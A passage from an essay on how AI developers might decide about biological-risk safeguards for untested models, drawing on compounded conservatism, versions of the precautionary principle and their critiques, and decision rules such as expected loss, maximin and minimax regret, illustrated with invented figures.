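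One would expect these reductions if the original figures were upper bounds, but they don't show how far above the truth the other figures were. Finkel thought that scientists looked harder for reasons to lower the estimates than for reasons to raise them. He saw this as an advantage of starting high, since researchers would tend to correct the error. But that works only if someone does the research, and so few people run trials of what AI adds in the laboratory that an inflated estimate could last for years.

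### How cautious inputs multiply

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, objected that several small exaggerations can compound into a very large one. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor doubles each of them to be safe, the result is 32 times too high. In one case they describe, experts tried just two plausible values for each of three factors in the cancer risk from a dry-cleaning fluid. The highest and lowest results differed by a factor of 35,000, and standard EPA procedure would have produced an estimate at the top of that range.

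The same thing can happen with the steps of a biological attack. Someone who thinks that each of five independent steps has a 30% chance of success should give the whole project a 0.24% chance. If they write 60% for each step to be safe, the estimate becomes 7.8%. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by halving each figure, which makes the estimate 32 times too low.

Using a high percentile for each input has a similar effect. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, showed that multiplying the upper percentiles of independent inputs gives an even higher percentile of the result, an effect also called "creeping safety". For example, take five independent lognormal factors that are all equally uncertain, and set each at its 95th percentile, the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding:

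- On a logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle value.
- Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms, so the product is 5 × 1.645, or about 8.2, of those standard deviations above its own middle value.
- Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the product is only √5, or about 2.24, times that of one factor.
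- The product is therefore 8.2/2.24, or about 3.7, of its own standard deviations above the middle. This is close to the 99.99th percentile.

An assessor who multiplies the 95th percentiles of five factors, meaning to leave a 1 in 20 chance that the true risk is higher, actually leaves a chance of about 1 in 8,500. If each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median, the product is 243 times the median risk (3⁵). The true 95th percentile of the risk is only about 12 times the median, and the average is about three times the median.

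This calculation assumes that the factors are independent. If they always rose and fell together, the cautious product would stay at the 95th percentile. But Finkel also noted that when each factor is uncertain by about 25-fold in either direction, its average is almost as high as its 95th percentile. The cautious product is still at the 99.99th percentile, but it is less than twice the average product, and expected harm depends on that average.

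Finkel's point applies to only some parts of a biological risk estimate. The number of people who might attempt an attack could easily be 25 times higher or lower than someone's middle guess, so a high figure may be close to the average. But a step's chance of success can't exceed 100%, so if the middle guess is 30%, the true chance can be at most about three times that. Nichols and Zeckhauser's objection is therefore strongest for long chains of fairly likely steps, which is how people often describe biological attacks.

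Exaggerating risks also makes them hard to compare, because some estimates are exaggerated more than others. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, one chemical is twice as dangerous as another, but assessors overstate its risk twofold and the safer chemical's tenfold. The safer chemical then looks two and a half times as dangerous as the other, and a regulator may ban it in favour of the worse one. With AI, estimates would be most exaggerated for the least-studied models and kinds of user. A company could then focus on whatever it knew least about, even if a better-studied danger was greater.

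### Double counting and the loss of trust

Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed applying caution to the decision instead of the probability estimate. If people dread cancer more than other causes of death, a regulator can give more weight to preventing it without overstating how common it is. A company that thinks the harm from a missed danger would be 20 times the burden of safeguards can apply them whenever the probability of that harm is above 5%, the break-even point.

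That 5% already reflects how much worse a missed danger would be. If the evaluator also triples every estimate, a model with an unadjusted estimate of 1.7% will reach the bar. The company is then acting as if a missed danger would be 60 times as bad as applying the safeguards, although nobody chose that number. If a reviewer who doesn't know about this triples the estimate again, the effective bar falls below 0.6%. Each person may think they are adding a sensible margin, while legitimate researchers lose access to a useful model and nobody can explain why.

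Readers who discover the exaggeration may start to correct for it. Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted, without offering measurements, that policymakers would discount the estimates of assessors who always "cry wolf" and rely more on what was affordable or politically convenient. For example, someone who has learned to divide a company's figures by three will read an honest warning of 30% as 10%. Readers also can't tell which figures to correct, so they may discount ones that never contained a margin.

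A strict decision rule doesn't have this problem. People may think Company B's 5% threshold is too low, but they can argue about it openly without doubting the evaluator's 10% estimate.

### Stating likelihood and confidence separately

To support his case, Finkel wrote that in military intelligence, few people demanded best estimates of the probability of an attack rather than estimates of how high it might reasonably be. US intelligence agencies have since adopted rules that separate a judgement from the strength of the evidence for it. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, revised in 2015, analysts express likelihood on a scale from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). If they also give a level of confidence, which reflects the quality of their sources and reasoning, they must put it in a separate sentence.

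The agencies used this form for a biological question in 2021, when they published a summary of their views on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that natural exposure to an infected animal or to a closely related virus was most likely. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that a laboratory incident was most likely. Readers could see which way each group leaned and that none claimed to have strong evidence.

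An evaluator using this form for an AI model can report a 10% chance that the model would seriously help novices, and then explain that confidence is low because nobody has run a laboratory trial with a current model. Company A's evaluator had a real concern about the evidence but could express it only by changing the probability estimate.

The form would need some changes to suit catastrophic risks. The lowest label on the intelligence scale would make a 2% annual chance of a deadly pandemic sound negligible. The scale has no labels below 1%, though a 0.5% risk calls for a very different response from a 0.005% risk. Evaluators should therefore give numbers, or use bands that each cover a tenfold range.

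Some people will also misread "low confidence" as meaning that the danger is probably not real, and others will mentally raise the 10%, which brings back the double counting. It would be clearer to state how far a good trial could move the estimate in each direction.

A confidence label is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. In 2002, before the current rules, US agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its biological weapons programme. It was not, and a presidential commission later found that the agencies had relied largely on one source, who had made up his account. An evaluator who reports high confidence that a model is safe should therefore name the studies that support this judgement and say when several of them depend on the same graders, contractor or test questions.

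## The precautionary principle and the objections to it

The precautionary principle, often summed up as "better safe than sorry", is the best-known rule for acting on an unproven danger. It entered international law through a United Nations charter on nature in 1982, and governments have since written it into many agreements on health and the environment. Company B used a simple form of it when it lowered its threshold for models without a laboratory trial. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) likewise treats precaution as part of the decision, and warns against confusing it with the caution that scientists apply when they assess data.

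No single wording has won general agreement. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson identified three parts that the versions have in common:

- a harm condition, which sets the kind of damage that matters
- a knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence of that damage there has to be
- a remedy, which sets what someone must then do

A version becomes more demanding if it covers lesser harms, accepts weaker evidence or calls for stricter action.

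### One untested model under three versions

A developer may have a new AI model that outscores experts on virology tests and helps biologists write better plans, but that nobody has tried out in a laboratory. The developer could withhold the model, release it with filters that block dangerous biology questions from everyone except approved researchers, or release it without filters.

The weakest of the three best-known versions of the principle is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992. The strongest is in the *Wingspread Statement*, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998 at a conference of the Science and Environmental Health Network. The European Commission's version falls between them.

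| Version | Harm | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| European Commission | Effects on health or the environment that exceed what society has chosen to accept | Reasonable grounds for concern, but too little data to determine the risk | Choose a proportionate response and review it as evidence arrives |
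| Wingspread | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautions, and make whoever proposes the activity prove its safety |

The Rio Declaration's precautionary principle concerns the environment, so it applies to an AI model only by analogy. It would stop the developer from citing the lack of a laboratory trial as a reason to postpone cheap, effective filters, but it would not require the filters. The developer could still leave them out because they blocked too much legitimate research or cost more than they were worth.

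The European Commission asks for a scientific evaluation first, as complete as possible, with the remaining uncertainties spelled out. Officials can then do nothing, warn the public, fund research or impose a ban, among other responses, but their choice must be proportionate and consistent with how they treat similar risks. They must also compare the advantages and disadvantages of acting and not acting, and prefer a less restrictive measure that gives the same protection. For the untested model, these requirements favour filters with exemptions over withholding the model, if the filters work well enough.

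Precautionary measures are provisional. They last as long as the data are inadequate and society considers the risk too high, and someone has to look for the missing data in the meantime. Paying for a laboratory trial would therefore be part of the precaution. The measures also have to start strict, because a developer can loosen its filters after a reassuring trial but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

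Under the Wingspread statement, the developer may not release the model without filters unless it shows that doing so is safe. The statement does not set a standard of proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the idea is that the proponent should have to prove safety to some agreed threshold. Critics sometimes assume instead that the statement demands absolute certainty, which would stop almost any new technology. Wingspread also calls for an open, democratic process that includes the people who might be affected. That would be hard to arrange for biological weapons because some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish.

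The burden of proof also affects how much research gets done. If a product is presumed safe until someone shows otherwise, its maker may prefer not to study its risks. European law puts the burden on the makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives, who must do the research before they can sell these products. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, although officials can shift the burden case by case. Shifting it to AI developers would give them a reason to pay for the missing trials.

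### The charge that precaution forbids everything

In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. The versions he meant require governments to regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Regulation carries risks of its own, so the same rule also forbids it.

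Filters on an untested model might block a question that matters to a vaccine researcher, and people could die if the vaccine is delayed. Withholding the model might delay many more projects. Both options pose possible health risks supported only by speculative evidence, so a rule that forbids releasing the model without filters on those grounds also forbids releasing it with filters or withholding it.

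The economist Alan Randall replied that Sunstein's argument assumes, without saying so, that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and the risks are often very unequal. This is a good reply to the claim that precaution always defeats itself, but it doesn't settle the case of AI, because restricting AI could delay a vaccine during a pandemic, which would also be a severe harm. Sunstein's objection has some force against withholding a model from everybody, and much less against filters that can be switched off for approved researchers.

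Sunstein also thought that weak versions like Rio are trivial, because nobody claims that regulators need complete proof before they act. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagreed. He argued that Rio rules out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever evidence is lacking, including cost-benefit analysis if it can't proceed without numerical probabilities. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos was linked to lung disease, which suggests that people do not always follow the supposedly trivial rule. Some people also fail to follow it with AI when they conclude that a model is safe because nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

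### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal objection. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved that the principle conflicts with other conditions that a reasonable decision rule ought to meet. His stronger theorem combines four conditions, which need no numerical probabilities, only rankings such as "more likely" and "less likely":

- *Precaution.* If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to end in catastrophe, choose the other. This applies only if the two catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
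- *Trade-offs.* If a very good outcome becomes less likely and a merely good one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a catastrophe exactly makes up for the loss. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
- *Dominance.* If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, don't prefer the other.
- *Ordering.* Any two options can be compared, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

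No rule can meet all four conditions, mainly because the first two conflict. For example, filters might make great medical advances less likely and modest ones more likely, but also make a man-made epidemic less likely. According to the trade-off condition, some reduction in the chance of an epidemic exactly compensates for the lost advances, so that the filtered and unfiltered releases are equally good. But according to the precaution condition, the filtered release must be better even then, because an epidemic is less likely.

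Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepted the proof but raised three objections to its premises. First, the theorem assumes that the decision-maker can list every possible outcome, whereas many people think precaution matters most when nobody can. The hole in the ozone layer, for instance, came as a surprise. This objection matters little for biological risk from AI, because people know which outcome they fear but not how probable it is.

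His second objection is that nobody who believes in precaution would accept the trade-off condition. Peterson himself described the intuition behind the principle as the view that some outcomes are so bad that we ought to avoid them even if the possible benefits are enormous. The trade-off condition denies this, so its conflict with the principle is unsurprising.

The third objection is that Peterson's precaution condition takes into account only the most likely way each option could end in disaster. Boyer-Kassem gives the example of a team that can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first method kills the team in one situation, which has a 10% chance of arising, and the second kills them in five situations, each with a 6% chance, or 30% altogether. Peterson's condition favours the second method because 6% is lower than 10%, a result no supporter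 of precaution would want, since that method is three times as likely to kill the team.

Peterson conceded in his reply that the idea behind the trade-off condition "is at odds with the precautionary principle". In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem concluded that the theorem only shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. On his view, someone who refuses to trade catastrophes against ordinary benefits has unusual values but has not made a logical mistake.

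That defence is consistent, but Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that it has a drawback. Stewart proved a more general theorem that doesn't assume people can compare every pair of options or rank every likelihood. He also replaced the trade-off condition with a much weaker one. It requires only one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, including a catastrophic one, in which the option more likely to lead to catastrophe is still acceptable. His precaution condition counts every way a catastrophe could happen, so the nuclear example doesn't refute it.

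Most people accept some added risk of catastrophe in exchange for ordinary benefits. Air travel makes a pandemic more likely by carrying infections between continents, yet hardly anyone thinks governments should end it. Anyone who would keep air travel can't also hold that we must always choose the option with the lower chance of catastrophe. They would need to either explain why an AI model is different or let its benefits count. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, similarly found that two other formulations of the principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

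Peterson thought the principle could still work as a rule about what to believe. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, part of his proposal is to prefer false alarms to missed dangers. In an earlier paper he argued that it is more important for decision-makers' beliefs to be likely to protect health than to be true. But putting protection ahead of truth repeats the mistake of Company A's evaluator, who reported 30% instead of 10%.

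Stewart's proposal applies precaution as the second of two steps. The decision-maker first considers every probability estimate that is reasonable given the evidence, and discards any option that isn't the best on at least one of them. They then choose the remaining option that does best on its least favourable estimate. If reasonable people disagree about whether filters are worth having, release with filters and release without them both survive the first step, and the second will usually favour filters. Withholding the model drops out at the first step if even the most pessimistic reasonable estimate doesn't justify it. Without the laboratory trial, the range of reasonable estimates is wider, so more of the decision depends on precaution.

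Other philosophers reverse the order, so that decision-makers first avoid catastrophe and then maximise benefits. This will appeal to people who think no benefit could justify a catastrophic risk. Its weakness is that even the smallest difference in the chance of a catastrophe outweighs any benefit.

### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's tests

Stephen Gardiner, who writes on the ethics of climate change, tried to rescue the principle in 2006 by restricting it. His "core" version tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad, a method known as maximin. This is far too timid as a general rule, since it would stop anyone from crossing a road. Gardiner therefore applied it only when four conditions hold:

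1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The feared outcomes are realistic.

The untested model comes close to meeting the first condition, although test scores do put some limits on a reasonable estimate. It meets the third, because a pandemic is unacceptable. Whether it meets the second depends on the precaution. Filters with exemptions would inconvenience most users only slightly, so they might meet it, but few people would say they care little about the medical research that a withheld model could have sped up.

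Comparing guaranteed minimums also doesn't tell the developer what to do, because the worst case is a pandemic whichever option it chooses. Pandemics can also arise naturally, and an attacker could use another company's model or none at all. The rule becomes more useful if the developer counts only disasters that its own model would help to cause, but the rule then ignores disasters that the model might have helped to prevent.

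The philosopher Greg Bognar argued that Gardiner's rule is redundant because people would reach the same decisions by treating all possible outcomes as equally likely and choosing the option with the best average result. Defenders of precaution reply that this assumes knowledge that people don't have. For the untested model, it could mean assuming a 50% chance that releasing it leads to a pandemic, which nobody believes. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objected that no single principle captures what people think about the standard cases, and that a handful of separate practices, like those navigators use, captures it better.

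Steel's version is more flexible. He starts from Rio's requirement that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. The decision-makers then choose a safety target, and the weakest evidence requirement that still gives a usable rule. Two tests, which Steel groups under the heading of proportionality, decide what is usable:

- *Consistency.* The rule must not also recommend against the precaution.
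- *Efficiency.* Among the precautions that pass the first test, choose the least costly.

The first test, consistency, addresses Sunstein's objection. Suppose the target is to avoid any decision that leads to a million deaths. Requiring only that someone can imagine how this might happen is too weak, because the rule would then forbid both the unfiltered release and the filters, which one can imagine delaying a vital vaccine. If the rule instead requires test results that support the main steps from the decision to the deaths, it might still forbid the unfiltered release, but it would allow the filters because nobody has comparable evidence against them. Withholding the model might also pass the consistency test, but the efficiency test would favour the filters if they were enough to meet the target.

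The consistency test is probably the most practical of the repairs, but it can be too easy to pass. If nobody has studied whether filters slow vaccine research, there will be no evidence that they do, and they will look harmless for the same bad reason that an untested model can. Anyone who applies the test fairly has to look as hard for the harms of a safeguard as for the harms of the model.

### Versions for catastrophe and ruin

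Some writers avoid the charge of paralysis by reserving the principle for the worst outcomes. Sunstein himself supports a version limited to catastrophic harm. Another version, which Boyer-Kassem quotes from Steel's work, requires phasing out or significantly restricting any activity that could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Filters are arguably a significant restriction, so this version would allow the developer to release the model with them.

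Restricting a precautionary rule to severe harms isn't enough if the rule ignores probability. In 2003 Peterson described a rule that excludes every option with a non-zero chance of an outcome worse than some limit. No decision by an AI developer reduces the chance of a pandemic to zero, so this rule would leave the developer with no options.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) presents the strictest catastrophe version of the principle. It restricts the principle to "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, such as human extinction. Where ruin is possible, Taleb and his colleagues want no action without near-certainty that it is safe, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes it. They favor ordinary risk management for lesser harms, including those from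 nuclear energy, but think that genetically modified crops threaten ruin and need severe limits.

They give two arguments for treating ruin differently. The first is that repeating a small risk makes ruin likely. Taking a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin once may seem reasonable, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined, and the chance approaches 100% with further repetition. The second is that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is also infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

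The first argument has force for AI, because companies release new models every few months and each decision can look harmless by itself. But it assumes that the risk doesn't shrink with each release. If the risk started at 1 in 10,000 and halved each time, the chance of ruin would stay below 1 in 5,000 however many releases there were. The risk from AI could rise or fall, since models are becoming more capable while safeguards and defences against disease may also improve.

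The argument from infinite harm is weaker. Withholding a model also has some tiny chance of contributing to ruin, for example if the model would have helped stop an exceptionally deadly natural pandemic. Both options then have infinite expected harm, so expected harm can't be used to rank them, which brings back Sunstein's paralysis. Taleb and colleagues could answer that natural risks are practically zero, because life on Earth has survived them for billions of years. But that treats some probabilities as small enough to ignore, and someone could say the same about the risk from a particular AI model. The survival of life in general is also limited evidence about the survival of one species.

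For the untested model, the outcome depends on what counts as ruin. Taleb and colleagues include pandemics among their examples of extreme events, and infectious diseases do spread through a connected world. But humanity has recovered from terrible pandemics, including the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions of people. Only a pandemic far worse than that would be ruin in their sense. If a developer's model did create a risk of one, filters would be enough only if it were nearly certain that they worked. A study of a few hundred volunteers can't provide near-certainty, even if its results are reassuring, so the missing trial makes almost no difference to the decision under this version of the principle.

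### How much evidence is enough

Critics often complain that any imaginable harm would trigger the principle, so a developer would have to take precautions against pure science fiction. Most supporters agree that this would be absurd, and require the threat to be at least plausible. *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station Radiofrequency Exposures* describes a UNESCO expert group that asked for grounds for concern that are "plausible or tenable".

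"Plausible" is vague, but it has some content. The philosopher David Resnik requires scientific arguments for taking a threat seriously, such as precedents, analogies with known dangers, or a good fit with what scientists already know. He doesn't require a particular probability, and allows that a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost certainly won't happen. The European Commission is willing to act on a view that only a minority of scientists hold, as long as those scientists are credible and reputable.

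The versions differ a good deal in what they need before they apply.

| Version | Minimum evidence | Does the untested model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rio and Wingspread | A threat, with no stated standard of evidence | Yes |
| European Commission | An identified harm and reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Yes |
| Gardiner | A realistic outcome whose probability nobody can estimate securely | Yes, though his condition about gains may fail |
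| Peterson's precaution condition | A catastrophe that is not negligibly unlikely, and sufficiently more likely under one option | Unclear |
| Taleb and colleagues | A sound argument that the harm could spread worldwide and be irreversible | Only for the most extreme pandemics |

The "yes" answers rest on several kinds of evidence. Pandemics happen, so the harm is real. Tests show that models know a great deal about laboratory work, and biologists have written better plans with their help. Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 letter attacks are precedents for people trying to cause harm with biology. The evidence is weakest on whether models help with physical laboratory work. In the trial with 153 novices, the best estimate was a modest benefit, within a range that included no benefit at all. Still, the evidence supports a credible account of how a disaster could happen, which is enough to meet a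 plausibility test.

Not every model necessarily meets the standard for special precautions. If a model did badly on virology questions, a developer could reasonably decide that it didn't need them. A standard that every possible model met would confirm the critics' complaint.

Versions of the precautionary principle that are limited to catastrophe prescribe the strictest remedies, but they apply to the outcomes with the least evidence. The worst outcomes would more likely involve the novel threats that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers, and all the published laboratory trials have tested novices.

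Randall responds to this kind of problem by requiring stronger evidence or a more serious threat for a more drastic remedy, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He also lowers the standard for remedies that are likely to produce new evidence. Under this scheme, a developer would need a fairly strong case to withhold the untested model indefinitely, but a weaker one to release it with filters while paying for a laboratory trial.

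## Decision rules for when probabilities are unknown

Randall's scheme sets no threshold for how likely a danger must be to justify safeguards. A developer can calculate one if it is willing to put numbers on what it could lose. This is harder under deep uncertainty, when nobody can defend a single probability for the danger. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for such cases, and these rules can lead to three different decisions about the same untested AI model.

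### The break-even probability

The table shows invented losses for a developer with an untested model.

| Option | Loss if the model gives attackers serious help | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 1,000 | 0 |
| Release with safeguards | 100 | 10 |
| Withhold | 60 | 60 |

The harm of 1,000 is an average over all possible outcomes, including those in which nobody uses the model in an attack. Safeguards prevent most of this harm but hinder legitimate researchers, which is a loss of 10 even if the model is harmless. Withholding the model loses benefits worth 60, whether or not it is dangerous. The units don't matter, because multiplying every figure by the same number would not change which option is best.

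The expected loss of an option is the average of its two losses, weighted by how likely each one is. If p is the probability that the model gives serious help, the expected losses are:

- without safeguards: 1,000p
- with safeguards: 100p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 90p
- withholding: 60

The first two are equal when 1,000p = 10 + 90p, so the break-even probability is 10/910, or about 1.1%. Above that, safeguards reduce expected loss. Withholding has a lower expected loss than safeguards only if p is above about 56%.

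A danger with a probability of 1.1% can be worth acting on. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that people routinely insure themselves against less likely dangers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is below 5%, and most of the risks that people insure against, such as a car crash in a given year, fall in that range.

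The break-even probability is only as reliable as the loss estimates used to calculate it. If serious help would do ten times as much harm, with or without safeguards, the break-even probability falls to about 0.11%. If safeguards on a harmless model cause a loss of 50 instead of 10, it rises to about 5.3%. Two people who agree on how likely the danger is can therefore disagree about safeguards if they weigh the harm of a pandemic against delayed medical research differently.

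### Three rules that disagree

Suppose the developer's best estimate of p is 0.5%. The expected loss is 5 without safeguards, 10.45 with them and 60 for withholding, so the developer should release the model without safeguards.

Maximin compares only the worst losses, which are 1,000, 100 and 60, so the developer should withhold the model.

Under minimax regret, a developer chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the option that would have been best in hindsight. If the model turns out to give serious help, withholding it would have been best, with a loss of 60. Releasing it with safeguards would have led to a loss of 100, so the regret is 40. In this example, releasing with safeguards has the smallest maximum regret.

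| Option | Regret if the model gives serious help | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 940 | 0 | 940 |
| Release with safeguards | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Withhold | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Expected loss is the only one of these rules that uses the developer's beliefs about how likely the danger is. If those beliefs are accurate, following it over many separate decisions gives the lowest average loss. However, it requires a specific probability, and a small difference can change the decision. At 0.5% the developer should go without safeguards, while at 1.5% it should use them, because the expected loss is 15 without them and 11.35 with them. No one could reliably tell those two probabilities apart without a laboratory trial. The rule also doesn't account for the weight of the evidence behind the probability.

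Someone who uses expected loss can partly answer this by comparing how much each possible mistake would add to it. If the true probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is about 9 higher with safeguards than without them. If the true probability is 5%, it is 35.5 higher without them. A developer that thinks these two values are equally likely should use their average, 2.55%, and choose safeguards.

Maximin requires no probabilities, and it guarantees that the loss will not exceed 60. But the developer would have to withhold the model even if the chance of serious help was one in a billion, which is why Gardiner restricted the rule to special conditions. The choice can also depend on a detail unrelated to the danger. If the loss from withholding were 101 instead of 60, maximin would favour safeguards.

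Minimax regret is less cautious than rules that count only harm, because it also counts lost benefits. It still ignores probabilities, so it gives the same answer whether a danger is almost certain or almost impossible. Another defect is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice among the others.

For example, suppose the developer could also withhold the model and pay for a crash programme of defences against disease. If the model would have given serious help, rival models probably will too, and the defences limit the harm, so the loss is only 20. If the model is harmless, the money is wasted and the loss is 200. The lowest possible loss with a dangerous model is now 20 instead of 60, so the largest regret for safeguards rises from 40 to 80. The largest regret stays at 60 for withholding without the programme and is 200 for the programme. The developer should now withhold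 the model without the programme, even though the only change was the addition of an option it rejects.

Expected loss and maximin don't have this defect, because each option's score depends only on its own losses. But no rule can select an option that nobody has listed, so a short search for better options may matter more than a debate about which rule to use. Suppose the developer could release the model to only a few hundred vetted organisations, with a loss of 50 if the model gives serious help and 20 if it doesn't. Both maximin and minimax regret would favour this limited release over all three original options.

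### Working with a range of probabilities

A developer that can't defend an estimate of 0.5% may still be confident that the probability is between 0.1% and 5%. It can then calculate each option's expected loss at every probability in that range and choose the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. The highest expected loss is 50 for release without safeguards, 14.5 for release with safeguards, and 60 for withholding, so the developer should release with safeguards.

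The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its theoretical basis in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They began with a betting puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Each of two urns holds 100 balls. The first has 50 red and 50 black, and the second has red and black in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. They typically don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn.

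No single probability explains this. Someone who thinks black is less than 50% likely in the second urn must think red is more than 50% likely, and should prefer a bet on red from the second urn to any bet on the first. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested that people have too little information to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of them and judge each bet by the probability least favourable to it. If someone thinks the second urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on either colour has a worst-case expected value of $30, compared with $50 for the first urn.

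They then proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will act as if following this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, such as being able to rank all the options consistently. Two are distinctive:

- *Uncertainty aversion.* If two options are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either. In the second urn, for instance, letting a coin decide whether to bet on red or black gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.
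- *Certainty independence.* If one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same guaranteed outcome.

The theorem gives the rule a formal basis but doesn't determine which range the developer should use, because Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of probabilities from a person's choices, not from evidence. In this example, only the top of the range affects the choice, since every option becomes worse or stays the same as p rises. Under this rule, the developer should do without safeguards if the top is 1% instead of 5%, and withhold the model if it is 60%. If the range ran from 0% to 100%, the rule would be the same as maximin. One pessimistic expert can therefore determine the choice, and evidence that raised the bottom of the range from 0.1% to 4% would not affect it.

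Changing the invented losses also affects each rule's result differently. The last column of the next table shows the results if serious help did ten times as much harm, raising the loss to 10,000 without safeguards and 1,000 with them.

| Rule | Scores without safeguards, with them, and for withholding | Choice | Choice if serious help does ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at 0.5% | 5; 10.45; 60 | No safeguards | Safeguards |
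| Maximin | 1,000; 100; 60 | Withhold | Withhold |
| Minimax regret | 940; 40; 60 | Safeguards | Withhold |
| Worst-case expected loss, 0.1% to 5% | 50; 14.5; 60 | Safeguards | Safeguards, by 59.5 to 60 |

The economist Charles Manski has argued for years that advisers should use rules like these when they can't defend a single model. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) builds on the statistical decision theory that Abraham Wald began developing in the early 1940s. According to Gilboa and Schmeidler, Wald thought that minimising the worst expected loss was generally reasonable when the probabilities were unknown. For the untested model, this rule seems the most sensible of those that avoid a single estimate, provided the developer explains where the top of the range came from.

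### When the safety argument may be wrong

A developer could try to avoid choosing between rules by showing that the danger is tiny. It might list five barriers an attacker would have to overcome, give the attacker a 10% chance at each, and multiply to get one in 100,000. At that probability, safeguards would cost about a thousand times the expected harm of going without them.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability also has to include the chance that the argument is wrong:

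P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A), the figure in the report, is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed.

In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's, with almost all of that estimate coming from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

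The same reasoning applies to the developer's five barriers, which may not be independent. Suppose the argument has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw and, if it does, the model has a 30% chance of giving serious help. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes 1.5 percentage points to the overall probability of serious help.

| Calculated probability of serious help | Probability after allowing for a flawed argument |
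|---|---|
| 1% | 2.45% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| One in 100,000 | 1.5% |
| One in a billion | 1.5% |

Every figure in the right-hand column is above the break-even probability of 1.1%. Making the calculated risk smaller doesn't help once most of the total risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. A second, independent argument for safety would help much more. If it also had a 5% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only 0.25% of the time, which would reduce the risk from flaws from 1.5% to 0.075%. Two benchmarks that share questions or graders would not count as independent.

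Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. They also divide the possible mistakes into three kinds, with a historical example of each:

- *Calculation.* NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
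- *Model.* The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the explosion reached 15 megatons.
- *Theory.* Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from inside.

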